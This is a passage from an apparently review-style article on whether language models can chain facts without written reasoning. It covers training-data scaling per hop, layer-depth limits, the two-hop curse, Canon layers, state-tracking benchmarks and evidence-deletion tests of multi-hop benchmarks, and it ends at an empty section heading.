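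Models can also fail to combine facts they have memorised. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied questions such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Their models recalled the individual facts with 97% accuracy but failed to combine them in a single pass. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the pretraining text. This helped with new questions about people who had appeared in such combinations, but never with questions about people who had not.

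The experiment supports the view that knowing each fact is not enough. But it doesn't explain the scores on 2-hop-L, where the names are new and the prompt contains all the facts. A model can't have been trained on those people, so any skill it has must work for names it has never seen combined.

The restriction to latent answers, given without writing out the intermediate step, matters most for ordinary use. A model that first wrote down who shares Bob's birth year would do two separate lookups. Allen-Zhu's models got a single lookup right at least 99% of the time when there was no background text. If they were equally good at finding the linked person, they would get both steps right about 98% of the time, compared with 33% to 50% without writing anything. The 98% is only an estimate, because 2-hop-L doesn't test models that write out the first step.

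Balesni and colleagues describe the wider evidence on latent two-hop answers as mixed. Models often fail at two-hop questions even when they can answer each step separately, but they sometimes succeed, and larger models may do better. Many of the successes may be memorised answers. 2-hop-L rules out memorisation by using random names and years, so the 8B Transformers' score of 50% is modest but fairly clean evidence that pretraining can begin to teach the skill.

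## Is the missing ingredient scale, data or architecture?

A base model might guess on two-hop questions because it is too small, because its training text rarely requires it to chain two facts, or because its design makes chaining hard to learn. The evidence suggests that the training text is the main cause. Small networks learn to chain many facts when their training examples require it, and much larger networks usually fail without such examples. Size and design also matter, mostly because they change how much training a network needs.

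Much of this evidence concerns facts that a network has memorised, so it applies only partly to the birth-year test and BABILong, which state the facts in the input.

### The data cost of each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on text about 500 invented people. The people are divided into five tiers of 100, and twenty relations, such as instructor, teacher and advisor, link each person to people in the next tier. The training text includes a profile of each person that lists all their links ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert"), and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed directly by the answer. The test uses new questions of the same kind, which the network has to answer without writing any steps. Guessing among the 100 people in a tier would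 score 1%.

A network with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters learned to answer two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, half of all possible two-hop questions. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop examples, it performed close to chance, so Yao and colleagues kept adding more. A dash in the table means that there are too few different questions to provide that many examples.

| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
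|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | – | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

Each extra hop multiplied the data needed by about ten. In a smaller world of 250 people and ten relations, the network needed 4,000 questions for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

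Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they tested only three chain lengths, and the thresholds are rough. The four-hop threshold could be anywhere between one and two million, and the two-hop threshold could be below 20,000, the fewest questions they tried. Exponential growth is still plausible because the number of possible questions also grows exponentially. With twenty relations there are 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The network needed to see half of the two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop questions, so the share it learned to answer without having seen them grew with each hop.

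To test this explanation, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two steps of four-hop questions to a single relation each. The network then learned the task from 20,000 examples, which suggests that the number of training examples needed depends on the number of relation combinations rather than the number of facts in the chain. The test doesn't fully separate the two, though, because if the first two relations never change, a network can shorten the chain by memorising a direct link from each starting person to the person two tiers up.

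In the smaller world, a larger network with about 774 million parameters needed as many questions as the smaller network, 20,000 for three hops and 80,000 for four.

### Why longer chains need more layers

Yao and colleagues used probes and patching on the four-hop network and found that it identified the bridge people one after another at the last token of the prompt. Changing the first bridge person had the most effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the others in deeper layers. Guo and colleagues found the same layer-by-layer lookup in a small network that read its facts from the prompt.

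If a network works this way, a shallow one should fail on long chains. The table shows the accuracy of shallower networks in the smaller world, where guessing scores 2%. Each was trained on enough questions for the 12-layer network to succeed.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

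In each column, accuracy first passes 90% at one more layer than the number of hops.

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. In their questions, the relations come before the person's name, as in "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer". A Transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the relations before it reaches the name. The four tokens from the name onwards must then collect a summary of the relations through attention. With *L* layers, *H* attention heads and vectors of *d* numbers stored in *p* bits each, that summary holds at most 4*LpdH* bits.

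The summary has to work for any starting person, so it must identify the combined effect of all *k* relations. Yao and colleagues constructed two relations that can be combined in at least 1.5ᵏ ways with different effects. Telling these apart takes more than *k*/2 bits, which gives

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

The proof assumes that where the network attends does not depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, but they could not prove the bound without it.

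The bound shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it is far too weak to explain the results in the table. For a network with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains longer than that. The measurements on shallow networks are much better evidence that a few extra hops need a few extra layers.

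### What a curriculum saves

A network needs less training data if it learns short chains first. Yao and colleagues trained one network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop questions. It reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. A network trained on the same mixture of lengths from the start still needed two million, so the reduction came from the order of the questions.

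The saving is smaller than a factor of twenty because the network also trained on 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, which brought the total to 232,000, about a ninth of two million. For three-hop questions, the curriculum needed 72,000 examples, compared with 200,000 without it. Even with the curriculum, each extra hop required more data.

### People who never appear in a chain

Yao and colleagues tested the network on new combinations of facts that it had already used in other chains. In the two-hop training set, each fact that could serve as a second step did so in about ten questions.

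Karmim and colleagues tested networks on people whose facts had never appeared in chained text, such as a mention of the birthday of somebody's friend. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. During pretraining, the networks read several versions of everyone's biography, but they read chained text about only one group, the exposed group. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group. After pretraining, the networks trained briefly on questions about some of the exposed people.

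Networks of 124 to 774 million parameters learned the single facts, but when the training text contained no chains about anyone, they scored about 1% on two-hop questions about the unexposed group. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of extra text for the exposed group. One only restated single facts as bare records of person, relation and value. The other eight contained chains, written as sentences, records or both, and only some named the bridge person. The table gives four of the results for the smallest network.

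| Chained text in pretraining | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, unexposed people | Single facts, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Records that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and records | 76% | 1% | 82% |

The fall in the last column explains some of the failures on unexposed people, because a network can't combine single facts it no longer recalls. But in the bottom row, the network still recalled 82% of the single facts and got 1% of the two-hop questions right.

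The scores for exposed people may overstate what the networks learned. A sentence about the birthday of somebody's friend can state the answer to a two-hop question outright, so a network could store that answer without chaining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues also concluded that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a method that works for anyone.

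The experiment can't show whether the starting person or the bridge person has to appear in chained text, because an unexposed person's friend is always unexposed too.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni and colleagues found the same failure in much larger models and first published it under the name "two-hop curse". They invented 693 sets of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For 450 sets, they trained models on the single facts and on two-hop questions, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts.

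On two-hop questions about those 243 sets, Llama 3 8B scored zero without written steps but answered well with them. GPT-4o also stayed at chance. The models had not made partial progress either. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer no higher probability than answers shuffled at random among the questions. Balesni and colleagues added a training signal that pushed the tenth of Llama's 32 layers to represent the spouse. This worked for the people in training but did not carry over to new ones.

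Later experiments by the same researchers show that the failure is not general. Llama 3 8B scored above zero when the two facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the person's name and the city then occur together and the model can learn a direct link between them. The model also scored above zero, without further training, when the prompt stated the facts alongside ten distracting sets of facts.

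A better test of chaining used one invented fact and one real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 collections of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so with perfect chaining it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly.

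The invented people had never appeared in chained text, so Karmim and colleagues' result does not hold for every new person. The difference is probably in the bridge. Ordinary text mentions Scala in many contexts, sometimes as the starting point for another fact, but it contained no such mentions of the spouses and friends in the failed experiments. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in a small network, which failed on facts it had never used as a second step. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent "Scala" differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the starting point of another, but they could not explain why real facts avoid the problem.

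### Chains that emerge during pretraining

These experiments used invented facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested two-hop questions about real facts on OLMo 7B, a model whose developers released its training text and many intermediate versions. In one example, the model has to name the country that held the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, which requires recalling 1984 and then the United States.

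A model may also know such an answer because the person and the country often appear together in its training text. Yang and colleagues could rule this out for OLMo by searching that text and keeping only questions whose starting person and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They tested 557 versions of the model, one for every thousand training steps.

For 110 two-hop questions, the model knew both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. A model trained on general text can therefore begin to chain memorised facts without special examples, but this one did so for only about one question in eight. That count is generous because it includes questions the model may have answered correctly only for a while.

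Larger models did somewhat better. On questions whose individual facts both models knew, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size helped much more when the models could write out their steps.

The subject of the facts mattered far more than model size. The best models connected more than 80% of facts linked by a country but only about 6% of those linked by a year. The models and their architecture were the same in both cases, so the gap has to come from the facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text presents facts about countries together more often.

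Scale and data are hard to separate in real pretraining, because a larger training corpus also contains more passages that require chaining facts.

### What carries over to facts in the input

In 2-hop-L, the two-hop birth-year test, every name is new. The rule that a network can use a fact as a second step only if it did so in training doesn't apply there, because attention can look up a fact in the prompt from any layer. The finding that each extra hop needs ten times as much training data may not apply either, since it came from combinations of memorised relations.

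Two findings are likely to carry over. Both kinds of network look up one fact per layer, at least on short chains, and neither learns to do this without examples that require it. Results on an artificial task called Depo suggest that large amounts of training on facts in the input can let a network follow much longer chains.

### Following links around a shuffled cycle

Allen-Zhu designed Depo to measure how many links a network can follow without writing any steps. Each input describes a cycle in which every item points to the next, but lists the links in random order. For the cycle A→D→B→C→A, the input might be:

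- B → C
- A → D
- C → A
- D → B
- Which item is three steps after A?

The answer is C. Every input has a new cycle, so a network can't memorise any links. In training, the cycles have from 3 to as many as 375 items, and the questions require from one step up to a fixed maximum of 8 or 16. The networks have 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million parameters.

A standard 12-layer Transformer could follow about four links. When the training questions went up to eight steps, it scored near zero even on four-step questions. A modified Transformer scored above 50% on eight steps, and in a second version of the task with smaller cycles, it reached high accuracy on sixteen.

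By Guo and colleagues' count, a network that made one lookup per layer would need 17 layers for sixteen steps. These networks have at most 12, so they must use a faster method. One possibility is to work out where every item leads after two steps, then use those results to jump four steps, then eight, then sixteen. Allen-Zhu's preliminary probes suggest that the networks process the cycle before they reach the first question. The small network that Guo and colleagues trained did not learn such a method, but its task required only two hops.

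One Depo run took between 10 and 128 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 40,000 hours on a faster chip, and that model got only half of the simplest two-hop questions right. The small networks still trained on a lot of data. A run on the eight-step version used 23 to 29 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as an academic-scale pretraining run, and nearly all of them were cycles and questions about those cycles.

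Allen-Zhu argues that when models fail at complex reasoning, the cause is usually their training data and not their design. Results on Depo support this for facts in the input, but the networks were trained and tested on the same artificial format, so their success does not show that they could follow links in ordinary prose.

### What Canon layers change

The modification that extended the Transformer's reach is the Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector with those of its three predecessors. If *h*ₜ is the vector at token *t*, the layer replaces it with

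*h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

The weights *w* are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Allen-Zhu inserted the operation at up to four points in every layer, which increased the parameter count by at most about 0.5%.

Canon layers can copy information between neighbouring tokens, which attention otherwise has to do. In the birth-year example, a network without these layers can find "1987" by searching for Ann only after an earlier attention step has copied "Ann" to the year.

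But saving one copying step can't explain a two- to fourfold gain in the number of hops. The gain also extends beyond neighbouring tokens. In the sixteen-step version of Depo, each name takes five to seven tokens, so a single link is much longer than the four tokens a Canon layer covers. Most of the gain disappeared when Allen-Zhu put Canon layers only in the first layer of the network. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference to one-step questions but a large difference to longer ones.

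Allen-Zhu's explanation is that networks learn Depo in order, first one step, then two, then three. The lower layers have to keep adjusting while the upper layers learn the next step, because a good answer to a two-step question may leave out information that a three-step question needs. In training, these corrections have to travel down through the layers and back to earlier tokens, and Canon layers give them a direct path. He infers this from the learning curves and has not traced the corrections inside the networks. He expects that a standard Transformer would learn the same task with enough training.

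Canon layers also helped linear models, raising the simplest one tested from one hop to four. Linear models still fell well short of Transformers, struggling to reach 99% accuracy on even one or two steps. Small errors compound over a chain, so a network that got each step right 95% of the time would answer 81% of four-step questions correctly and 44% of sixteen-step questions.

Adding Canon layers did not produce two-hop skill in ordinary pretraining. At academic scale, models with Canon layers stayed near chance on 2-hop-L, and the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50% with or without these layers. A better architecture seems to help models learn a skill faster when the training data includes examples of it, but does little when the data rarely requires that skill.

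### Should reasoning examples come early in pretraining?

Allen-Zhu recommends in Part 4.2 that developers mix retrieval and multi-hop questions, real or generated, into pretraining data from an early stage. He thinks simple two-hop examples should appear well before the first trillion tokens, while harder material such as competition mathematics can come later. Many developers instead save most of their explicit reasoning data for the last part of pretraining or for post-training.

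He gives several reasons for thinking this is too late. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, also failed in the error-correction experiment described earlier. In another of his experiments, models that could recall memorised facts could not classify or compare them without first writing them down. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning a base model can already do. More speculatively, he argues that a model organises its internal states while it absorbs knowledge, and that later training would have to reorganise them.

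Some results with memorised facts support his view. When Karmim and colleagues added two-hop questions only after pretraining, accuracy rose to just 8% for the people in those questions and stayed at 1% for others. More extensive further training worked for the people in the questions but made the networks forget facts about the others. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on worked examples for 450 sets of facts, but the models did not learn to chain the facts in the other 243 sets.

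Other results suggest that a model can still learn the skill after pretraining on ordinary text. Yao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had pretrained this way. In the larger world, it needed as many questions as a network starting from random weights, 200,000 for three hops and two million for four, and it reached 100% on both tasks with enough data. In the smaller world it needed more, 40,000 questions instead of 20,000 for three hops and 200,000 instead of 80,000 for four. Pretraining had therefore given it no head start. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-2 is small and the pretrained version used a different position encoding.

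The strongest evidence against the claim that post-training comes too late is from Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama2-7B for only 1,000 steps and found that it learned to pick the right chain from several in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's evidence for the claim comes from error correction and memorised knowledge, whereas Guo and colleagues tested facts in the input, as 2-hop-L does. The claim therefore looks doubtful for questions of that kind, though brief training on one form of prompt may still teach a narrower skill than pretraining would.

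Allen-Zhu partly accepts the objection. He notes that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can do, depending on the model and the length of training, and he says the skill can be added later, but only with a lot of training. The disagreement is therefore about how much training is needed. Yao and colleagues found that the order of examples can change that amount about ninefold, but they varied only the order of short and long chains and did not compare reasoning examples given before and after a large amount of general text.

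Allen-Zhu did not make that comparison either. All 64 of his models trained on the same web text with no added two-hop questions, so he inferred his advice from the models' failure. A direct test would pretrain two identical models on the same text and the same two-hop examples, spreading the examples throughout training for one model and saving them until the end for the other. Each run would take about 7,000 chip-hours at 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

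## Do the strongest current models still fail?

Assistants from 2025 and 2026 answer most short multi-hop questions correctly if they can write out their reasoning. Without written steps, the best of them can chain roughly four or five facts from memory, whereas older models rarely managed two. Even strong reasoning models fail when a long text keeps changing the same facts, and they lose accuracy when the text contains a false chain of facts that resembles the right one.

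### BABILong in 2025 and 2026

Stanford AIMS Lab lists BABILong as saturated, but QA3, the three-fact task, may be an exception. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes QA3 as a task that even frontier models have not saturated. Most systems did worst on QA3 in a comparison by Sorokin and colleagues that included proprietary models.

Some of the remaining difficulty may come from ambiguous questions. One question is where the football was before the garden, but the football has entered the garden more than once. The answer key accepts only "bathroom", where the football was before its most recent visit. "Bedroom" is also plausible, since the question does not specify which visit.

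Some of the newest BABILong scores come from small models with modified attention and are weak evidence about leading assistants. *STILL* (2026), for example, adapts Llama-3.1-8B to keep only 256 tokens in memory. The adapted model answered every QA1 question correctly when given only the facts, but only 10% with 4K tokens of text.

Recent comparisons of leading models use tests other than BABILong. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compared ten models on five tasks, using HotpotQA for multi-hop questions, with enough distractor passages to fill about 128,000 words. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128K tokens and more. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but all did much worse as the tasks became harder. Because the tasks differ from BABILong's, neither comparison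 shows how far models have improved since 2024, when none reached 85% on two-fact questions in book text.

### Chaining facts without writing anything

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models hundreds of questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is element 86, radon. A reply counted as correct only if it began with the answer.

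Greenblatt designed the questions to make guessing and recall difficult. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score less than 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson rather than as a fact to look up. He used real facts that models already know instead of invented ones because of the two-hop curse, the failure to combine facts learned in further training.

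The table gives each model's accuracy with the most helpful prompt.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most helpful prompt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers hold no information about the question, but each gives the model another position at which to compute before it answers. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

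The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The near-chance scores on four hops support his estimate, since a model using hidden reasoning should have answered many of those questions correctly.

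Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Models released later in 2026 do better. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage roughly four or five hidden hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post tentatively suggests that looping, which passes a model's internal state through the same layers again, helps by giving the model several chances to recall a fact. This fits the earlier finding that a small network combines held-out facts much better when its lower and upper layers share weights.

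Greenblatt also ran a test closer to the birth-year test, in which the prompt contained a table of facts for each hop, such as a list of years and physics laureates. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly without written steps, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The tables contained many irrelevant entries, so the model had to pick out the right chain. Allen-Zhu's base models could not do this reliably even with only three chains.

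### What a written step changes

Written reasoning greatly improved Opus 4.5's score on the questions about remembered facts. When neither model wrote out its steps, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, scoring below 31% on two-hop questions. When Greenblatt let it reason first, it got 96.8% of all the questions right and more than 95% at every number of hops. It answered 99.7% of the individual lookups correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its low score without reasoning.

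As in the earlier examples, writing out each step leaves the model only one fact to recall at a time. Once it has written that Tesla died at 86, it only has to recall which element has atomic number 86, a fact it may have read many times.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) estimates how much larger a network has to be without written steps. Suppose a network has memorised facts about *N* entities linked by *R* relations and has to answer *k*-hop questions. If it writes out its steps, a one-layer Transformer can do this for any number of hops with vectors whose length grows in proportion to *R* log *N* + *k*. Without written steps, the paper's construction needs either a very wide layer or vectors whose length grows in proportion to *R*ᵏ log *N*. With ten relations, *R*ᵏ is 100 for two hops and 10,000 for four. These constructions are theoretical and may not describe how large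 models store facts, but the exponential growth resembles Yao and colleagues' result that each extra hop multiplied the training data needed by about ten.

The price of written reasoning is that errors can accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the answer, its accuracy on *k* steps is

accuracy = *p*ᵏ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would correctly answer 98% of two-step questions, 90% of ten-step questions and 74% of thirty-step questions. It would get half the questions wrong at about 69 steps, or at about 690 if it were 99.9% accurate per step. Small improvements per step therefore matter a great deal on long chains but hardly at all on two-hop questions. These figures assume that the model never notices a mistake, so one that checks its work can do better.

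*Omanic* (2026) tested models on questions that combine several single-hop questions. Without written steps, models got only about 60% of the combined questions right, even when they answered all the single-hop questions correctly. Written steps lowered the error rate at each hop, but models still failed more often on later hops than on earlier ones. Written steps did not help when a model lacked the facts, and they lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on questions where the model got three of the single hops wrong.

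Longer reasoning also stops helping quite early. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 26% of MuSiQue's four-hop questions correctly with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and 34% with 500. Its accuracy stayed at 33% to 34% with budgets of up to 10,000 tokens, so too small a reasoning budget did not cause most of the remaining errors.

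### A limit of 19 to 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that written reasoning breaks down on long tasks that require exact tracking. In their main test, a model is given 8, 12 or 16 items in scrambled order and has to list swaps of neighbouring items that produce a target order. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a model's "horizon" is the length at which its accuracy falls to 50%. Across twelve models, the horizon was between 19 and 31 swaps.

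GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30, and its horizon was about 22. Guo, Wu and Yiu explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the reasoning gets longer, because the model's attention spreads over more and more of its own text. For GPT-4o, they estimate that the chance of an error at step *d* is

*ε*(*d*) = 0.02 + 0.001*d*

It starts at about 2% and reaches 5% at step 30. The table compares this estimate with a fixed error of 2%.

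| Steps | Accuracy with a fixed 2% error | Accuracy with a growing error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% |
| 50 | 36% | 10% |

The growing error rate matches GPT-4o's scores closely, but Guo, Wu and Yiu chose its values to fit those scores. The shape of the curve is better evidence that the error rate grows. A fixed rate that gave 50% at 22 steps would still give 21% at 50 steps, but GPT-4o scored below 10% on puzzles longer than 50 steps. However, longer puzzles may also be harder because the model has to find the swaps as well as keep track of the items.

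The horizon also depends on the accuracy required. By the same formula, GPT-4o would fall below 95% accuracy after two or three steps.

Guo, Wu and Yiu compared written reasoning with tool use, in which the model could pass the puzzle to an exact solver. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with the solver. The remaining errors were mistakes in copying the puzzle to the tool or reading the result. Because this tool solves the whole puzzle, the gap is an upper limit on what tools can add.

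They also tried to close the gap without a tool:

- Giving the model the right number of swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average.
- Asking it to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one point.
- Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

They infer an architectural limit from the last result, but one small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for that. The horizon also rose with model size, from 19 or 20 swaps at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 at 70 to 72 billion.

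The twelve models included Claude Opus 4.5 (the newest), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama and Qwen models. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe these models' horizons as lower bounds. The range of 19 to 31 covers models up to late 2025 on one kind of puzzle, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

Models with tools can still struggle because they have to decide which tool to use next. *VAKRA* (2026) tests models on chains of tool calls in which each result determines the next call. All the models except GPT-5.5 lost over half their accuracy as the chains got longer.

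### StateBench and long series of changes

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) tests newer models on a simpler task. In its benchmark, StateBench, the text states every change and the model only has to report the final values. StateBench has four levels, which differ in the kind of change.

| Level | Example | What determines the current value of *x* |
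|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | *x* = 4, never changed | Any statement about *x* |
| Replacement | *x* = 4, later *x* = 2 | The latest statement about *x* |
| Self-reference | *x* = *x* + 5 | Every addition since *x* last received a fixed value |
| Reference to others | *x* = *y* | The value of *y* at that moment, which may itself be a copy |

The first two levels need one lookup per variable, like BABILong's QA1. The last two can require very long chains of dependent changes, with up to about 32,000 links on the last level.

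Each problem has between 2 and 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 changes. Petty and colleagues wrote the problems in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. The last format resembles bAbI, with sentences in which one person goes to wherever another person is now.

The four versions of each problem come from the same original, have the same number of variables, and are changed in the same places. A gap in accuracy between versions therefore comes mainly from the kind of change. bAbI and BABILong lack this control because their harder tasks also have longer stories.

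Petty and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. The four models did well on fixed values and replacement, but fell to chance on self-reference and reference to others once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each change takes roughly 15 to 25 tokens, so 10,000 tokens hold about 400 to 700 changes and 64,000 hold a few thousand.

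That is far more than 31 steps, but the two limits are not comparable. Guo, Wu and Yiu report the point where accuracy falls to 50%, while the StateBench figure is the point where it reaches chance level. The StateBench models also don't have to work out which changes to make. GPT-6 Astra was not among the four models.

One reason for the gap between the levels is that a larger share of the steps affects the final answer at the harder levels. In a typical problem at either of the first two levels, altering a value would affect the answer at only 8% of the steps, compared with about 75% at the other two levels. A model that misses one change will usually still answer correctly at the easier levels but not at the harder ones.

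Base models failed much earlier. Petty and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a Transformer and a hybrid with linear layers. Both did well on fixed values and reached about 90% on replacement. When values referred to other variables, both scored at chance level at every length, even though they only had to choose among five answers. These are the models' best results across the six formats, and small models in particular did much worse on the spreadsheet version than on the one resembling a needle test.

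Small networks can learn part of the task from direct training. Petty and colleagues trained networks of 275 million parameters on problems with up to 256 changes. Linear models called Gated DeltaNets then solved problems with 64,000 changes perfectly on the first three levels. Transformers lost accuracy at such lengths, and on the last level they failed to learn even problems of the length they trained on. But linear models do worse than Transformers at recalling a birth year from Wikipedia text.

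A conventional program can easily solve such tasks if the wording is fixed. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes one that finds the swapped pair in each line and carries out the swap. The program solved all 15 documents in a separate test, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 changes. Free-form text is harder because a system must first work out what each sentence changes.

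### Does a right answer show that a model chained the facts?

A high score on a multi-hop benchmark may overstate how often a model combines facts. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University test this by taking questions that a model answers correctly, removing the text that supports one hop, and asking again. They repeat this for each hop and compute the share of deletions that make the model fail. If a model gets a three-hop question wrong after two of the three deletions, that question scores 67%. The average over all the questions is the Behavioral Necessity Rate.

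They also deleted the same amount of irrelevant text, to check that shortening the text did not by itself lower accuracy. The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Necessity rate | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, irrelevant text removed | Accuracy, one hop's evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
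| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA (with false chains) | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| HotpotQA with Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On the three standard benchmarks, the models still gave the right answer after about three-quarters or more of the deletions. They may have remembered it, found it in a passage that the benchmark does not mark as evidence, or guessed it from the wording.

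The result means that a right answer on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model chained the facts. But a low rate does not prove that the models skipped the chain when they had the full text, because a model can follow the evidence when it is available and fall back on memory otherwise.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to remove the shortcuts. They replaced the people and things in each question with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory, and split some facts into several statements that the model has to combine. They also added a complete false chain for every hop. If the question concerns a manuscript by a man's son, for example, the text also describes one by his nephew and the museum that displays it.

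The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, so a right answer now depended on nearly every hop. Accuracy with the full text fell to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model. Of the wrong answers, 64% to 70% were the endpoint of a false chain. Recent models therefore still follow complete chains that start from the wrong fact, but much less often than the base models that Guo, Zhu and colleagues studied.

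Another question set, built for long documents, has 216 questions on texts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Tao and colleagues tested 16 models on it with multiple-choice answers. The best and worst models scored 59.2 points apart, compared with 13.9 points on the questions the set was based on. Similar scores on an ordinary benchmark can hide large differences in how well models follow a chain of reasoning.

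The necessity rate measures whether the answer depends on each piece of evidence, but not whether the model used the pieces in the intended order. Deleting a fact from the rebuilt questions leaves a complete false chain in the text, which makes a wrong answer more likely and probably raises the rate.

### What separates these models from the base models at chance?

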